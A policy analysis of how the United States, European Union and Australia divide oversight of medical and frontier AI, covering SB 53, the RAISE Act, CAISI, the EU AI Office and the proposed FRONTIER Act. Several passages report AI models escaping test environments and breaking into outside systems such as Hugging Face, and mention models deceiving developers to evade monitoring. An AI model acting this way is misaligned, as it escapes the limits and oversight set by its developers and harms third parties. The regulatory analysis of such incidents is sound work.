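| Standard that an outsider can measure | Phantom images | Samples with known contents | Qualifications and conduct | None in general use for a hospital's own installation |
| Routine outside check | Yearly | Every two years, plus proficiency tests | Yearly renewal, otherwise mainly complaints | None required |
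| Who pays | Mostly the clinic | The laboratory | The practitioner | The hospital, if it chooses to test |
| Shared records | FDA inspection records | CMS records | One public register | Incomplete incident reports |

The largest difference is that authorities license AI products and hospitals, but none of the three systems generally licenses a hospital to run AI. When a mammography clinic's images are poor, an inspector can act against the clinic without deciding whether the machine, the technician or the settings caused the fault. A hospital whose sepsis alert misses cases has no equivalent certificate that could be withdrawn. The closest equivalent is the Joint Commission's new certification, which is voluntary and does not test the products.

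Measurement is the harder part to copy. Proficiency testing works with five samples because a laboratory should be right nearly every time. Suppose a regulator sent hospitals five scans with tumours and passed any software that found at least four. Software that finds 90% of tumours would pass about 92% of the time, but software that finds only 70% would still pass about 53% of the time. With 100 scans and the same 80% pass mark, the better software would almost always pass and the worse would pass about 2% of the time. The method could work, but it would need far more cases and a separate set for each kind of tool.

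The test cases would have to stay secret, or developers could train their models on them. The cases would also need replacing as scanners and treatments changed. A national set of scans would show how the software handles a hospital's settings and equipment, but not how well it works for that hospital's own patients. For an AI scribe, testers could play recorded consultations and count the errors in the notes, but they would first have to agree on which omissions mattered.

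Paying for inspections is easier. Mammography clinics and laboratories pay fees, and hospitals could too, in principle, though a fee that is trivial for a large network might lead a rural hospital to give up a useful tool. Sharing records needs little new science either. A register of which hospital runs which version of which product would let an authority that finds a fault warn every hospital affected, and New South Wales already requires its agencies to register their AI. The American mammography and laboratory schemes started with a federal statute, and Australia's register started with an agreement among nine governments, but medical AI does not yet have such a statute or agreement.

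## How authority over frontier AI is divided

Many AI scribes and record summarisers run on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which its developer licenses to other companies. A fault in the model can reach a hospital through a product whose developer did not cause the fault and cannot repair it. Governments have begun to regulate the most capable of these models, known as frontier AI, separately from the products that run on them.

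Authority over frontier AI is divided differently from authority over medical products. In the United States, the federal government regulates medical devices, but only states have passed laws on frontier models. In the European Union, an EU-level authority has direct power over frontier models but not over medical devices. Australia has no law specific to frontier models at either the national or the state level.

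### California's SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on frontier AI and asked a group of researchers for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a less strict bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

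The act covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, according to BillTrack50. A company that builds a medical product on someone else's model normally has no duties under the act, regardless of how many patients use it.

According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks and applies national and international standards. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Each new or substantially modified model must come with a separate transparency report. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this report includes the model's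 intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers also include the results of their risk assessments and describe the part outsiders played.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. This narrow category covers catastrophes that have already happened, meaning single incidents of certain kinds that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers the theft of a model or loss of control over one if somebody dies or is injured, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A model that made hospital software slightly less accurate would almost never qualify.

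The state attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the act counts as large. No California agency can use the act to block a model's release or order its withdrawal. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will rely on anonymised summaries, which begin in January 2027 according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

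SB 53 also pre-empts local law. Cities and counties may not add their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

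New York will differ from California mainly in who receives the information and how soon. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee large developers, publish yearly reports and be able to write further rules. Developers must report a safety incident to New York within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days for California. California's law lets its officials pass incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government but doesn't require them to.

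Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as acting while the federal debate was stalled. Despite the federal campaign against state AI laws, Congress has not passed a statute that displaces either act.

### The federal testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's main body for testing frontier models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research and standards agency in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its staff develop voluntary standards and test models for risks such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

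No statute lets CAISI demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a developer. It relies on voluntary agreements, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. These gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. CAISI cannot force a company to fix faults found in testing.

American oversight separates expertise from legal power. CAISI has staff who can examine a model but cannot compel developers to cooperate. California can punish a developer for breaking its disclosure rules, but its Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Each would need the other's help to judge whether a developer's published account of its safety measures was true, and neither is required to provide it.

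### What the European AI Office can do

In the European Union, only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out two levels of duty. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give certain information to authorities and to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as a chemical attack or AI acting outside human control.

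The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Most leading Western companies signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times the penalty for one violation in California. The Commission can also fine a developer just for refusing to provide information or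 blocking an evaluation, a lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web.

Before it gained powers of compulsion in August, the AI Office had to negotiate for access to AI models. The EU sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, for months before the company agreed in June to share it. The office still faces limits. Zenner notes that models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that, before the new powers began, the office had about 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety.

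### When one company builds both the model and the system

The AI Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which is the finished product that people use. National authorities supervise most systems. If a Polish company builds a customer-service chatbot on an American company's model, the Polish authority supervises the chatbot and the AI Office supervises the model.

If one company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system, the European Commission's *Article 75* gives the AI Office exclusive power over the system as well. The developer then deals with one authority instead of 27, and that authority can examine the whole product. The AI Office also has exclusive power over AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

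Besides medical devices, exceptions to the same-company rule leave national authorities in charge of systems related to other products under EU product law, systems that run critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and many systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

The AI Office has power over the developer, and over an organisation that uses the system only if that organisation belongs to the same group as the developer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, leaves all other deployers under national supervision. If a hospital used a chatbot from the model's own developer, a national authority would therefore supervise the hospital and the AI Office would supervise the developer.

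The amended Act requires the two levels to share some information:

- A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office's control can ask the AI Office to assess it. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.
- A national authority that is investigating a high-risk system may be unable to get information about the underlying model. The AI Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.
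- Developers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's control must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which informs the member state where the developer or its legal representative is based.
- The AI Office must warn the national authority before it bans, restricts or recalls a system in that country.

The third rule has a weakness. If a model developer has its representative in Ireland and its system injures somebody in Greece, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. The rule doesn't specifically require it to inform the Greek authority, even though that authority supervises the organisation that was using the system.

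The first rule also depends on national appointments, because requests must go through each country's single point of contact, and many member states were late to name one.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the AI Office's first serious test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

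Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether developers test models in environments the models cannot leave.

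On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, these could open in December or slip to January, and the Commission had asked whether the agents hit any organisation based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies, so it may still decide not to open a case.

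### Whether the research exemption applies

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how these provisions apply when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Legal experts have doubted that the Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during testing.

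The companies' best argument would be that the exception for real-world testing does not cover an escape. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data on whether it complies. Nobody planned to test these models on Hugging Face's servers. If the models were not yet on sale in the EU, the episode could count as laboratory work that went wrong.

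The Commission could argue that the company's risk management breached the Act, whatever the status of the test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's text partly supports this argument, because it requires developers of the most advanced models to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. But that duty applies to models on the EU market, so the argument is much stronger if the escaped model, or an earlier version of it, was already on sale there.

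*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's research exemption is narrower than many researchers assume, and that scientists who publish code or models on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face may come under the Act. The paper's argument concerns deliberate publication, so it offers little guidance on a model that gets out by accident.

If the exemption applies, the AI Office can't fine either company for the escapes themselves. Member states could still use their criminal laws on hacking, but these generally require intent, which would be hard to prove against a company whose software broke in without being told to. Lawmakers are discussing whether to extend the Act to models in testing, according to MLex.

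SB 53, California's weaker law, is clearer on this point because it expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. It still might not have required a report of these break-ins. A break-in that injured nobody counts as a critical safety incident only if it was part of a catastrophe or involved the kind of deception the act describes.

### Australia's decision against mandatory guardrails

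In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Developers and deployers would have had to test their systems, keep records, allow human control and let others check their compliance. In December 2025 the government set this proposal aside in its National AI Plan and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, with changes where it found gaps.

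The government had announced an AI Safety Institute the month before, to start work in early 2026 within the Commonwealth industry department. The institute tests and monitors advanced AI, works with similar institutes abroad, and advises ministers and regulators, including the TGA. Like CAISI, it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or correct a fault, but the regulators can use their own powers if the problem falls within their laws.

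The Commonwealth's power over corporations would cover the main frontier developers, so this gap is not the result of constitutional limits. The government chose not to use that power for a general AI law.

Australia's states could also legislate, but none has a frontier AI law like California's. Their influence comes from running public hospitals, schools and police services and buying products for them. New South Wales and Western Australia already set conditions for AI in their public health services, and a state can refuse to buy a product if the supplier will not explain which model it uses. This gives a state no influence over a developer that is willing to lose its business.

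### A general-purpose model that summarises patient records

Suppose an American company develops a frontier model. A software firm uses it to build a product that condenses each patient's record into one page for the admitting doctor, and a public hospital buys the product. The developer then updates the model, and the summaries begin to leave out some drug allergies. A patient receives penicillin and has a severe reaction.

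| | Model | Product | Use in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general; New York's new office from January 2027; CAISI by agreement | FDA if it is a device; otherwise mainly consumer protection authorities | State health department, professional boards and CMS |
| European Union | AI Office | National device authority if it is a device; otherwise the national AI authority, or the AI Office if one company built both | National or regional health authorities; national AI authority for duties under the AI Act |
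| Australia | No authority with specific powers; AI Safety Institute by agreement | TGA if it is a device; otherwise mainly consumer protection agencies | State health department; national boards with Ahpra |

In the United States, the state health department can require the hospital to explain the injury but has no general power over a model developer in another state. The software firm and the hospital can read the developer's transparency report, which might warn against medical use, but their access to further information depends on their contracts. If the summariser is a medical device, the FDA can demand records from the software firm. The FDA's quality rules generally do not apply to companies that make only components, so it would have to work mainly through the software firm. The missing allergies are not a critical safety incident, so the developer does not have to report them to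 California or New York. CAISI could ask the developer what changed in the update, but the developer could decline to answer.

In the European Union, the software firm has a legal right to documentation on what the model can and cannot do. If the developer withholds it, the firm can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel. The national authority's powers depend on how the law classifies the summariser. If it is high-risk, the authority can seek the firm's documents, data sets and, in some cases, source code, and ask the AI Office for information about the model. The 30-day limit then applies.

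A program that only summarizes records for a doctor may be neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, in which case the national authority cannot use that route. The AI Office could still question the model's developer, but its main concern is large-scale harm, so it might not prioritize a few allergies missing from a summary.

If the American company sold the summariser itself, and the summariser was not a medical device, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the product, but not the hospital. A regional health department that wanted to know why the summaries had changed would have no direct right to an answer from the AI Office and would normally have to go through the national AI authority.

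In Australia, the state health department can order its hospital to stop using the summariser that day. If the product is a medical device, the TGA can require information from the sponsor, but the sponsor may know no more about the update than the hospital does. Western Australia's rules for its health services require suppliers to announce new AI features, but an update to the underlying model might not count as one. The state could ask the AI Safety Institute to compare the old and new versions of the model. The institute would need the developer's cooperation if the old version was no longer available.

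## What the health record predicts for frontier AI

The first laws on frontier models took effect only in 2025, so there is little direct evidence of how well divided oversight of these models works. There are decades of evidence on divided oversight in health. Each way a medical AI system can end up with nobody answerable for it suggests a testable prediction about frontier AI.

| Prediction | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Evidence so far |
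|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of size or revenue leave capable smaller and adapted models unexamined | A model below the threshold is as capable as those above it, and no authority has to examine it | Authorities bring such models under the rules soon after release | Supported |
| Lower-level authorities answer for uses without access to the model | An authority investigating an injury cannot learn which version was running or how the developer tested it | The authority gets this information by right, in time to use it | Mixed |
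| Where two levels could act, each defers, and developers start where rules are lightest | Both levels leave a known problem alone, and companies launch first in lenient places | One level acts although the other could, and companies launch everywhere at once | Mixed |
| Incident reports stay with the body that collects them | An authority that could act learns of an incident from the press or a yearly summary | Reports reach that authority within days | Untested |
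| Delegated enforcement lags behind the law | Duties begin before there are inspectors or auditors to check them | Inspectors and auditors are ready on the day | Supported |
| Blocking state law without a federal standard lowers protection | States lose rules, and no federal rule replaces them | A federal rule at least as strong starts at the same time | Untested |

"Untested" means that the deciding event has not happened yet. Some of the evidence is not fully independent of the predictions it supports. For example, the EU's late appointment of AI authorities helped suggest the prediction about delegated enforcement and also counts as evidence for it.

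### Models below the threshold

California, New York and Illinois all regulate models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces this threshold to a 2023 executive order that the Biden administration wrote before any model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025.

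Bommasani and colleagues, the experts who advised California's governor, counted DeepSeek's R1 among eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. Outside estimates put the training of R1's base model at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is 3% of the threshold California adopted later that year.

Adapted models can also escape oversight. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, reproducing much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's original act covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them. In the European Union, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally put a developer's duties on a company that adapts someone else's model only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training compute, and most adaptations take far less.

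Some models below the threshold still get examined. CAISI, the federal testing centre, tested DeepSeek models in 2025 without needing the company's cooperation, because anyone can download them. But no law required that test, and CAISI could not have ordered any change.

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and want lawmakers to be ready to replace both the measure and the number. LawAI, a legal think tank, considers compute an excellent first filter if regulators combine it with tests of what a model can do. The EU's law lets the Commission change its threshold and put a model below the threshold in the stricter group because of the model's capabilities.

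The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is less flexible. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes a power to raise the bill's thresholds but mentions none to lower them. Raising the thresholds would help if the bill came to cover too many models, and Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of over 200 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2030. It would not bring a small model under the bill if that model turned out to be dangerous.

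The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of regulating each model, as American law does with banks and insurers. This would cover a small model from a large company but still miss a capable model from a small company.

### Answering for uses without access to the model

The FRONTIER Act would divide oversight of AI much as American law divides oversight of medical devices. Only federal law would set developers' main duties, while states could regulate how AI is used. The largest developers would have to retain a federally licensed auditor, which could see unredacted records at any time. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the yearly compliance audit reports, apparently in redacted form. They could also sue for penalties and demand documents as part of the lawsuit.

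Many states might struggle to use better access if they had it. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. The reports gave more weight to benefits than to risks, which they tended to cover only cursorily. State policymakers often lack technical expertise, which is partly why they set up the committees. Committee reports are an indirect measure of enforcement capacity, though, because the officials who would investigate a company mostly work outside the committees.

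Two facts count against the prediction. First, some faults are visible from outside the company. A Pennsylvania investigator needed only a free account to catch a chatbot claiming to have a medical licence. Second, a national authority in the European Union that is investigating a high-risk system will be able to get information about the underlying model through the AI Office. No authority has had reason to do this yet, because the high-risk requirements do not start until December 2027.

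### Deferring, and starting where rules are light

Utah's prescription pilot suggested this prediction, because the FDA left supervision of the software to a state office that was also promoting it. American states have not deferred in the same way on frontier AI. Three have enacted laws, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The states acted while the federal government was trying to stop them. Congress itself did little, and in late September *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), from News From The States, reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms concerned electricity costs.

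Australia fits the prediction better. The Commonwealth set aside its proposed guardrails although it had the power to impose them, and no state has passed a law of its own.

Enforcement could still turn out as it did in the Utah case. New York and Illinois might leave enforcement against the same few companies to California, and California might expect the federal government to step in. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let the federal government freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A weak federal case could then have removed the state's lawsuit as a backup.

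Light rules have not determined where companies build their models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California. There is some evidence that rules affect where companies release them. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that handled images and text from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. State legislators may also compete with one another. New York began with a stricter law than California's, then amended it to use most of California's text, although legislators could equally have wanted consistent rules.

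Some companies say they want more regulation. In September OpenAI described a strategy of lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements while supporting some state legislation, according to the IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. This is some evidence that companies don't simply seek the lightest rules, but a company may also want a say in rules it expects to face anyway.

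### Incident reports

The European Union's AI Act creates two channels for reporting serious incidents. Developers of the most advanced models report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, under the article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers of high-risk systems generally report to national market surveillance authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). If one company's model fails inside another company's product, EU and national authorities may therefore each receive only part of the information about the failure.

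In the United States, reports under the FRONTIER Act would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them, but the summary describes no duty to alert a state whose attorney general had not opted in, even if the harm occurred there.

The prediction remains untested because hardly any reports are public. California's first anonymised summaries are due in January 2027, the month New York's law takes effect. The prediction would hold if CAISI or another state learned of a serious incident only by reading California's summary.

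The more immediate problem may be that companies do not report incidents at all, which is also a weakness of medical device reporting. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses two 2026 incidents to illustrate the risk of underreporting. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain this, and wants a broader reading of the law and stronger incentives for voluntary reports.

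### Delegated enforcement

The AI Act comes closest to a controlled comparison because it delegated part of its enforcement to member states and centralised the rest. Almost a year after the deadline, little more than a third of member states were known to have appointed both kinds of authority the Act requires, whereas the AI Office gained its powers over models on schedule. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the member states, because the AI Office had an extra year to prepare and did not need 27 parliaments to act.

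The FRONTIER Act would have private auditors check safety measures. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and auditors could apply only once the rules were written. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, expects the auditing market to take years to set up, according to the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the June draft would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

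Each developer would also choose its own auditor, as manufacturers in Europe choose their notified bodies. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that PIP chose, missed the fraud in PIP's breast implants for years. The bill has some protections against this. It forbids auditors to misrepresent material facts, requires them to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and has Congress's auditors report every year on whether the AI auditors are independent of the industry. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits in the June draft could expose trade secrets. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in reply to such worries that doing without the auditors would be riskier.

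### Blocking state law without a replacement

Congress has not displaced any state's frontier law, so this prediction has not had a real test. The closest case is Colorado, which replaced its AI Act with a weaker law after a federal lawsuit, but the original act concerned discrimination, and the lawsuit was only one of several causes. The White House has also lobbied against individual state bills, including one in Utah, according to Development Docket (2026).

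The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, notes that a moratorium, unlike pre-emption, only pauses state law and need not replace it with a federal rule. It recommends the Clean Air Act as a model for pre-emption because the Act lets states go beyond the federal baseline. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called pre-emption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice" (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*).

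A bill that includes a federal standard can still leave a temporary gap in protection. Carson points out that the FRONTIER Act would block state laws immediately, before any audits began. If state rules have a strictness of 1 and federal rules have a strictness of 2 but take three years to start working, people have no protection for three years and then twice as much as before. Their total protection takes six years to match what the state rules would have provided. For state strictness *s*, federal strictness *f* and a delay of *t* years, the totals are equal after *ft*/(*f* − *s*) years. With a federal strictness of 1.5 instead of 2, catching up takes nine years. If the federal rules are no stricter than the state's, the total never catches up.

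This overstates the loss from the FRONTIER Act, because its transparency and reporting duties could start before the audits. California does not require independent audits, so a slow audit market would not deprive Californians of an existing check.

### How frontier AI differs from medical AI

| Difference | Weakens the prediction about | Strengthens the prediction about |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Incident reports; delegated enforcement | None |
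| Harms that cross borders | None | Access to the model; incident reports |
| Frequent model changes | None | Thresholds; delegated enforcement |
| National security interests | Deferring | Incident reports |
| No settled safety standard | Blocking state law | Delegated enforcement |
| No licensed professional | None | Access to the model; incident reports |

The small number of developers is the best reason to expect oversight of frontier AI to go better than oversight of medical AI. The TGA has to regulate two to three million products, whereas one office could know every frontier developer, and a few dozen specialists might be enough to check them. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act covers only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, and few have. This advantage will shrink if Epoch AI's projection is right.

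When an AI model causes harm abroad, the victims are outside the jurisdiction of the authority with power over its developer. Patients usually live near their hospital, and a health department can visit it. If an American model breaks into an Australian agency's systems, the agency has to rely on the developer to find out what happened, or on officials in California or Brussels, who answer to other voters.

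The third difference is one of degree, because medical AI changes too, but a yearly audit may describe a model that its developer has already replaced. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

National security gives national governments their own reason to oversee AI. The FDA could leave prescription renewals to Utah, but a federal government is unlikely to let a state decide what to do about a model that helps people make biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend such a model, at first for up to 45 days, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. Security is also a reason to keep information from other authorities, and the bill would let developers redact their public reports for security reasons.

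The lack of a settled safety standard is a serious problem for auditors. A mammography inspector counts the specks visible in a test image, but an auditor under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about that. Without a standard, it is also hard to show how much protection people lose when Congress blocks a state's rule, so that prediction may be difficult to test even afterwards.

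Finally, most medical AI reaches patients through a doctor, who catches some errors, can report them, and can lose their licence. Nobody has that role when a person uses a chatbot at home or a company leaves an AI agent to work overnight. State licensing boards therefore have no one to discipline, and incident reporting, which was poor in medicine even with trained professionals present, depends more heavily on the developer.

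### Whether three health systems are enough

Australia, the United States and the European Union are all rich and have strong courts and regulators. Australia's device classes also largely follow Europe's, so those two systems share some faults. The three are not a random sample of health systems. Even if they were, and every mechanism had appeared in all three, the true share of systems with such gaps could be as low as about 37%, because at that share three randomly chosen systems would all have the gaps 5% of the time.

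The sample also overrepresents failures, because investigations, lawsuits and inquiries leave records, while an authority that quietly fixes a problem seldom does. England has similar gaps without a division between national and regional government, so even if a prediction came true for frontier AI, that would not prove the division caused the outcome.

The predictions therefore depend more on the reasons behind each gap than on the number of systems. For example, an authority in any country, rich or poor, cannot act on a report it does not receive. These reasons are more useful for predicting what kind of failure to expect than how often it will happen. Poorer countries might have worse gaps, because many rely on foreign approvals and have few inspectors of their own. Leaving out China matters more, because its companies develop some of the leading models under a central government that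 can overrule its provinces. Banks or nuclear plants might also be better comparisons than hospitals for rare, very large harms.

### The case for one national regime

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a uniform national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules. His office quotes him as saying that regulation must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute fears that a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*. In the same discussion, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing laws.

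Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) add a constitutional argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They rely on the "dormant" Commerce Clause, under which courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce excessively, even if Congress has not legislated. They argue that some state AI bills impose out-of-state costs that far outweigh the local benefits, and that Congress's inaction does not entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws.

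A frontier model is the same in every state, and few states could afford to test one, so the practical case for a national standard is strong. The evidence that differing state laws cause harm is weaker. CSIS sees an emerging consensus among state bills on published safety frameworks, and the definitions in California, New York and Illinois now largely match. A recent Supreme Court decision also weakens the constitutional argument against state rules. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. More fundamentally, there is no national regime yet, and advocates of uniformity have several times asked Congress to block state law without creating one.

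### The case for state action

The leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures, Marcus Evans Jr. and Barry Usher, strongly oppose any effort to override state AI laws and call for "partnership, not preemption" (S&P Global, 2025). The opposition crosses party lines. In June, Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

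The states' best argument is that they acted first. California's law was in force while Congress was still debating drafts that borrow its threshold and much of its approach. Bommasani and colleagues think states can pioneer policies while working towards harmonised rules that reduce the burden on developers. Voters also seem to want states involved. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters favoured a role for both state and federal regulators. That result counts against a purely state system as much as a purely federal one.

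Mei and Broyde (2025) give a harsher reply in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, arguing that American praise of state experiments often hides an absence of authority. Private companies deploy systems without any legislature's approval, and the institutions meant to protect people often lack jurisdiction. Mei and Broyde want representative local communities to be able to refuse such systems, rather than a single national regulator. Their criticism fits the frontier laws fairly well, since California can fine a developer but cannot order it to withdraw a model.

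### The case for dividing by function

A third group would have the higher level of government regulate models and the lower level regulate their uses. The European Union largely divides oversight this way already, and the FRONTIER Act would do so for the main duties that frontier laws impose. Perault and Ramaswamy want Congress to govern the national AI market and states to police harmful uses within their borders. Maldonado reaches a similar division based on the type of harm. Frontier laws deal with mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, while discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data arise from how people use a system. She would keep these layers of law separate but have them refer to each other where appropriate.

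According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the main objection is that states would lose their say over how companies build AI systems, which critics consider the most important stage for safety. Carson adds that loose drafting in the FRONTIER Act could make its ban cover state laws that protect patients and consumers.

Another objection to dividing AI oversight by function comes from the health record. Health regulation is already divided this way, with the higher level of government regulating products and the lower level regulating medical practice, and many of the gaps in medical AI oversight appeared along that boundary. If an update to a frontier model made a hospital's software fail, any resulting injury would again concern both levels.

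This division is nevertheless the most practical of the three, because testing a model takes rare skills and supervising its use takes local staff. National and state regulators would need to share information better than medical regulators do. A state investigating an injury would need a right to information about the model, like the one the EU's AI Act gives national authorities, and states would need to receive reports of harm within their borders without having to opt in. Congress could answer Carson's point about timing by delaying pre-emption until licensed auditors were working. It could also exempt states whose rules are at least as strict as the federal ones, as the laboratory scheme does.
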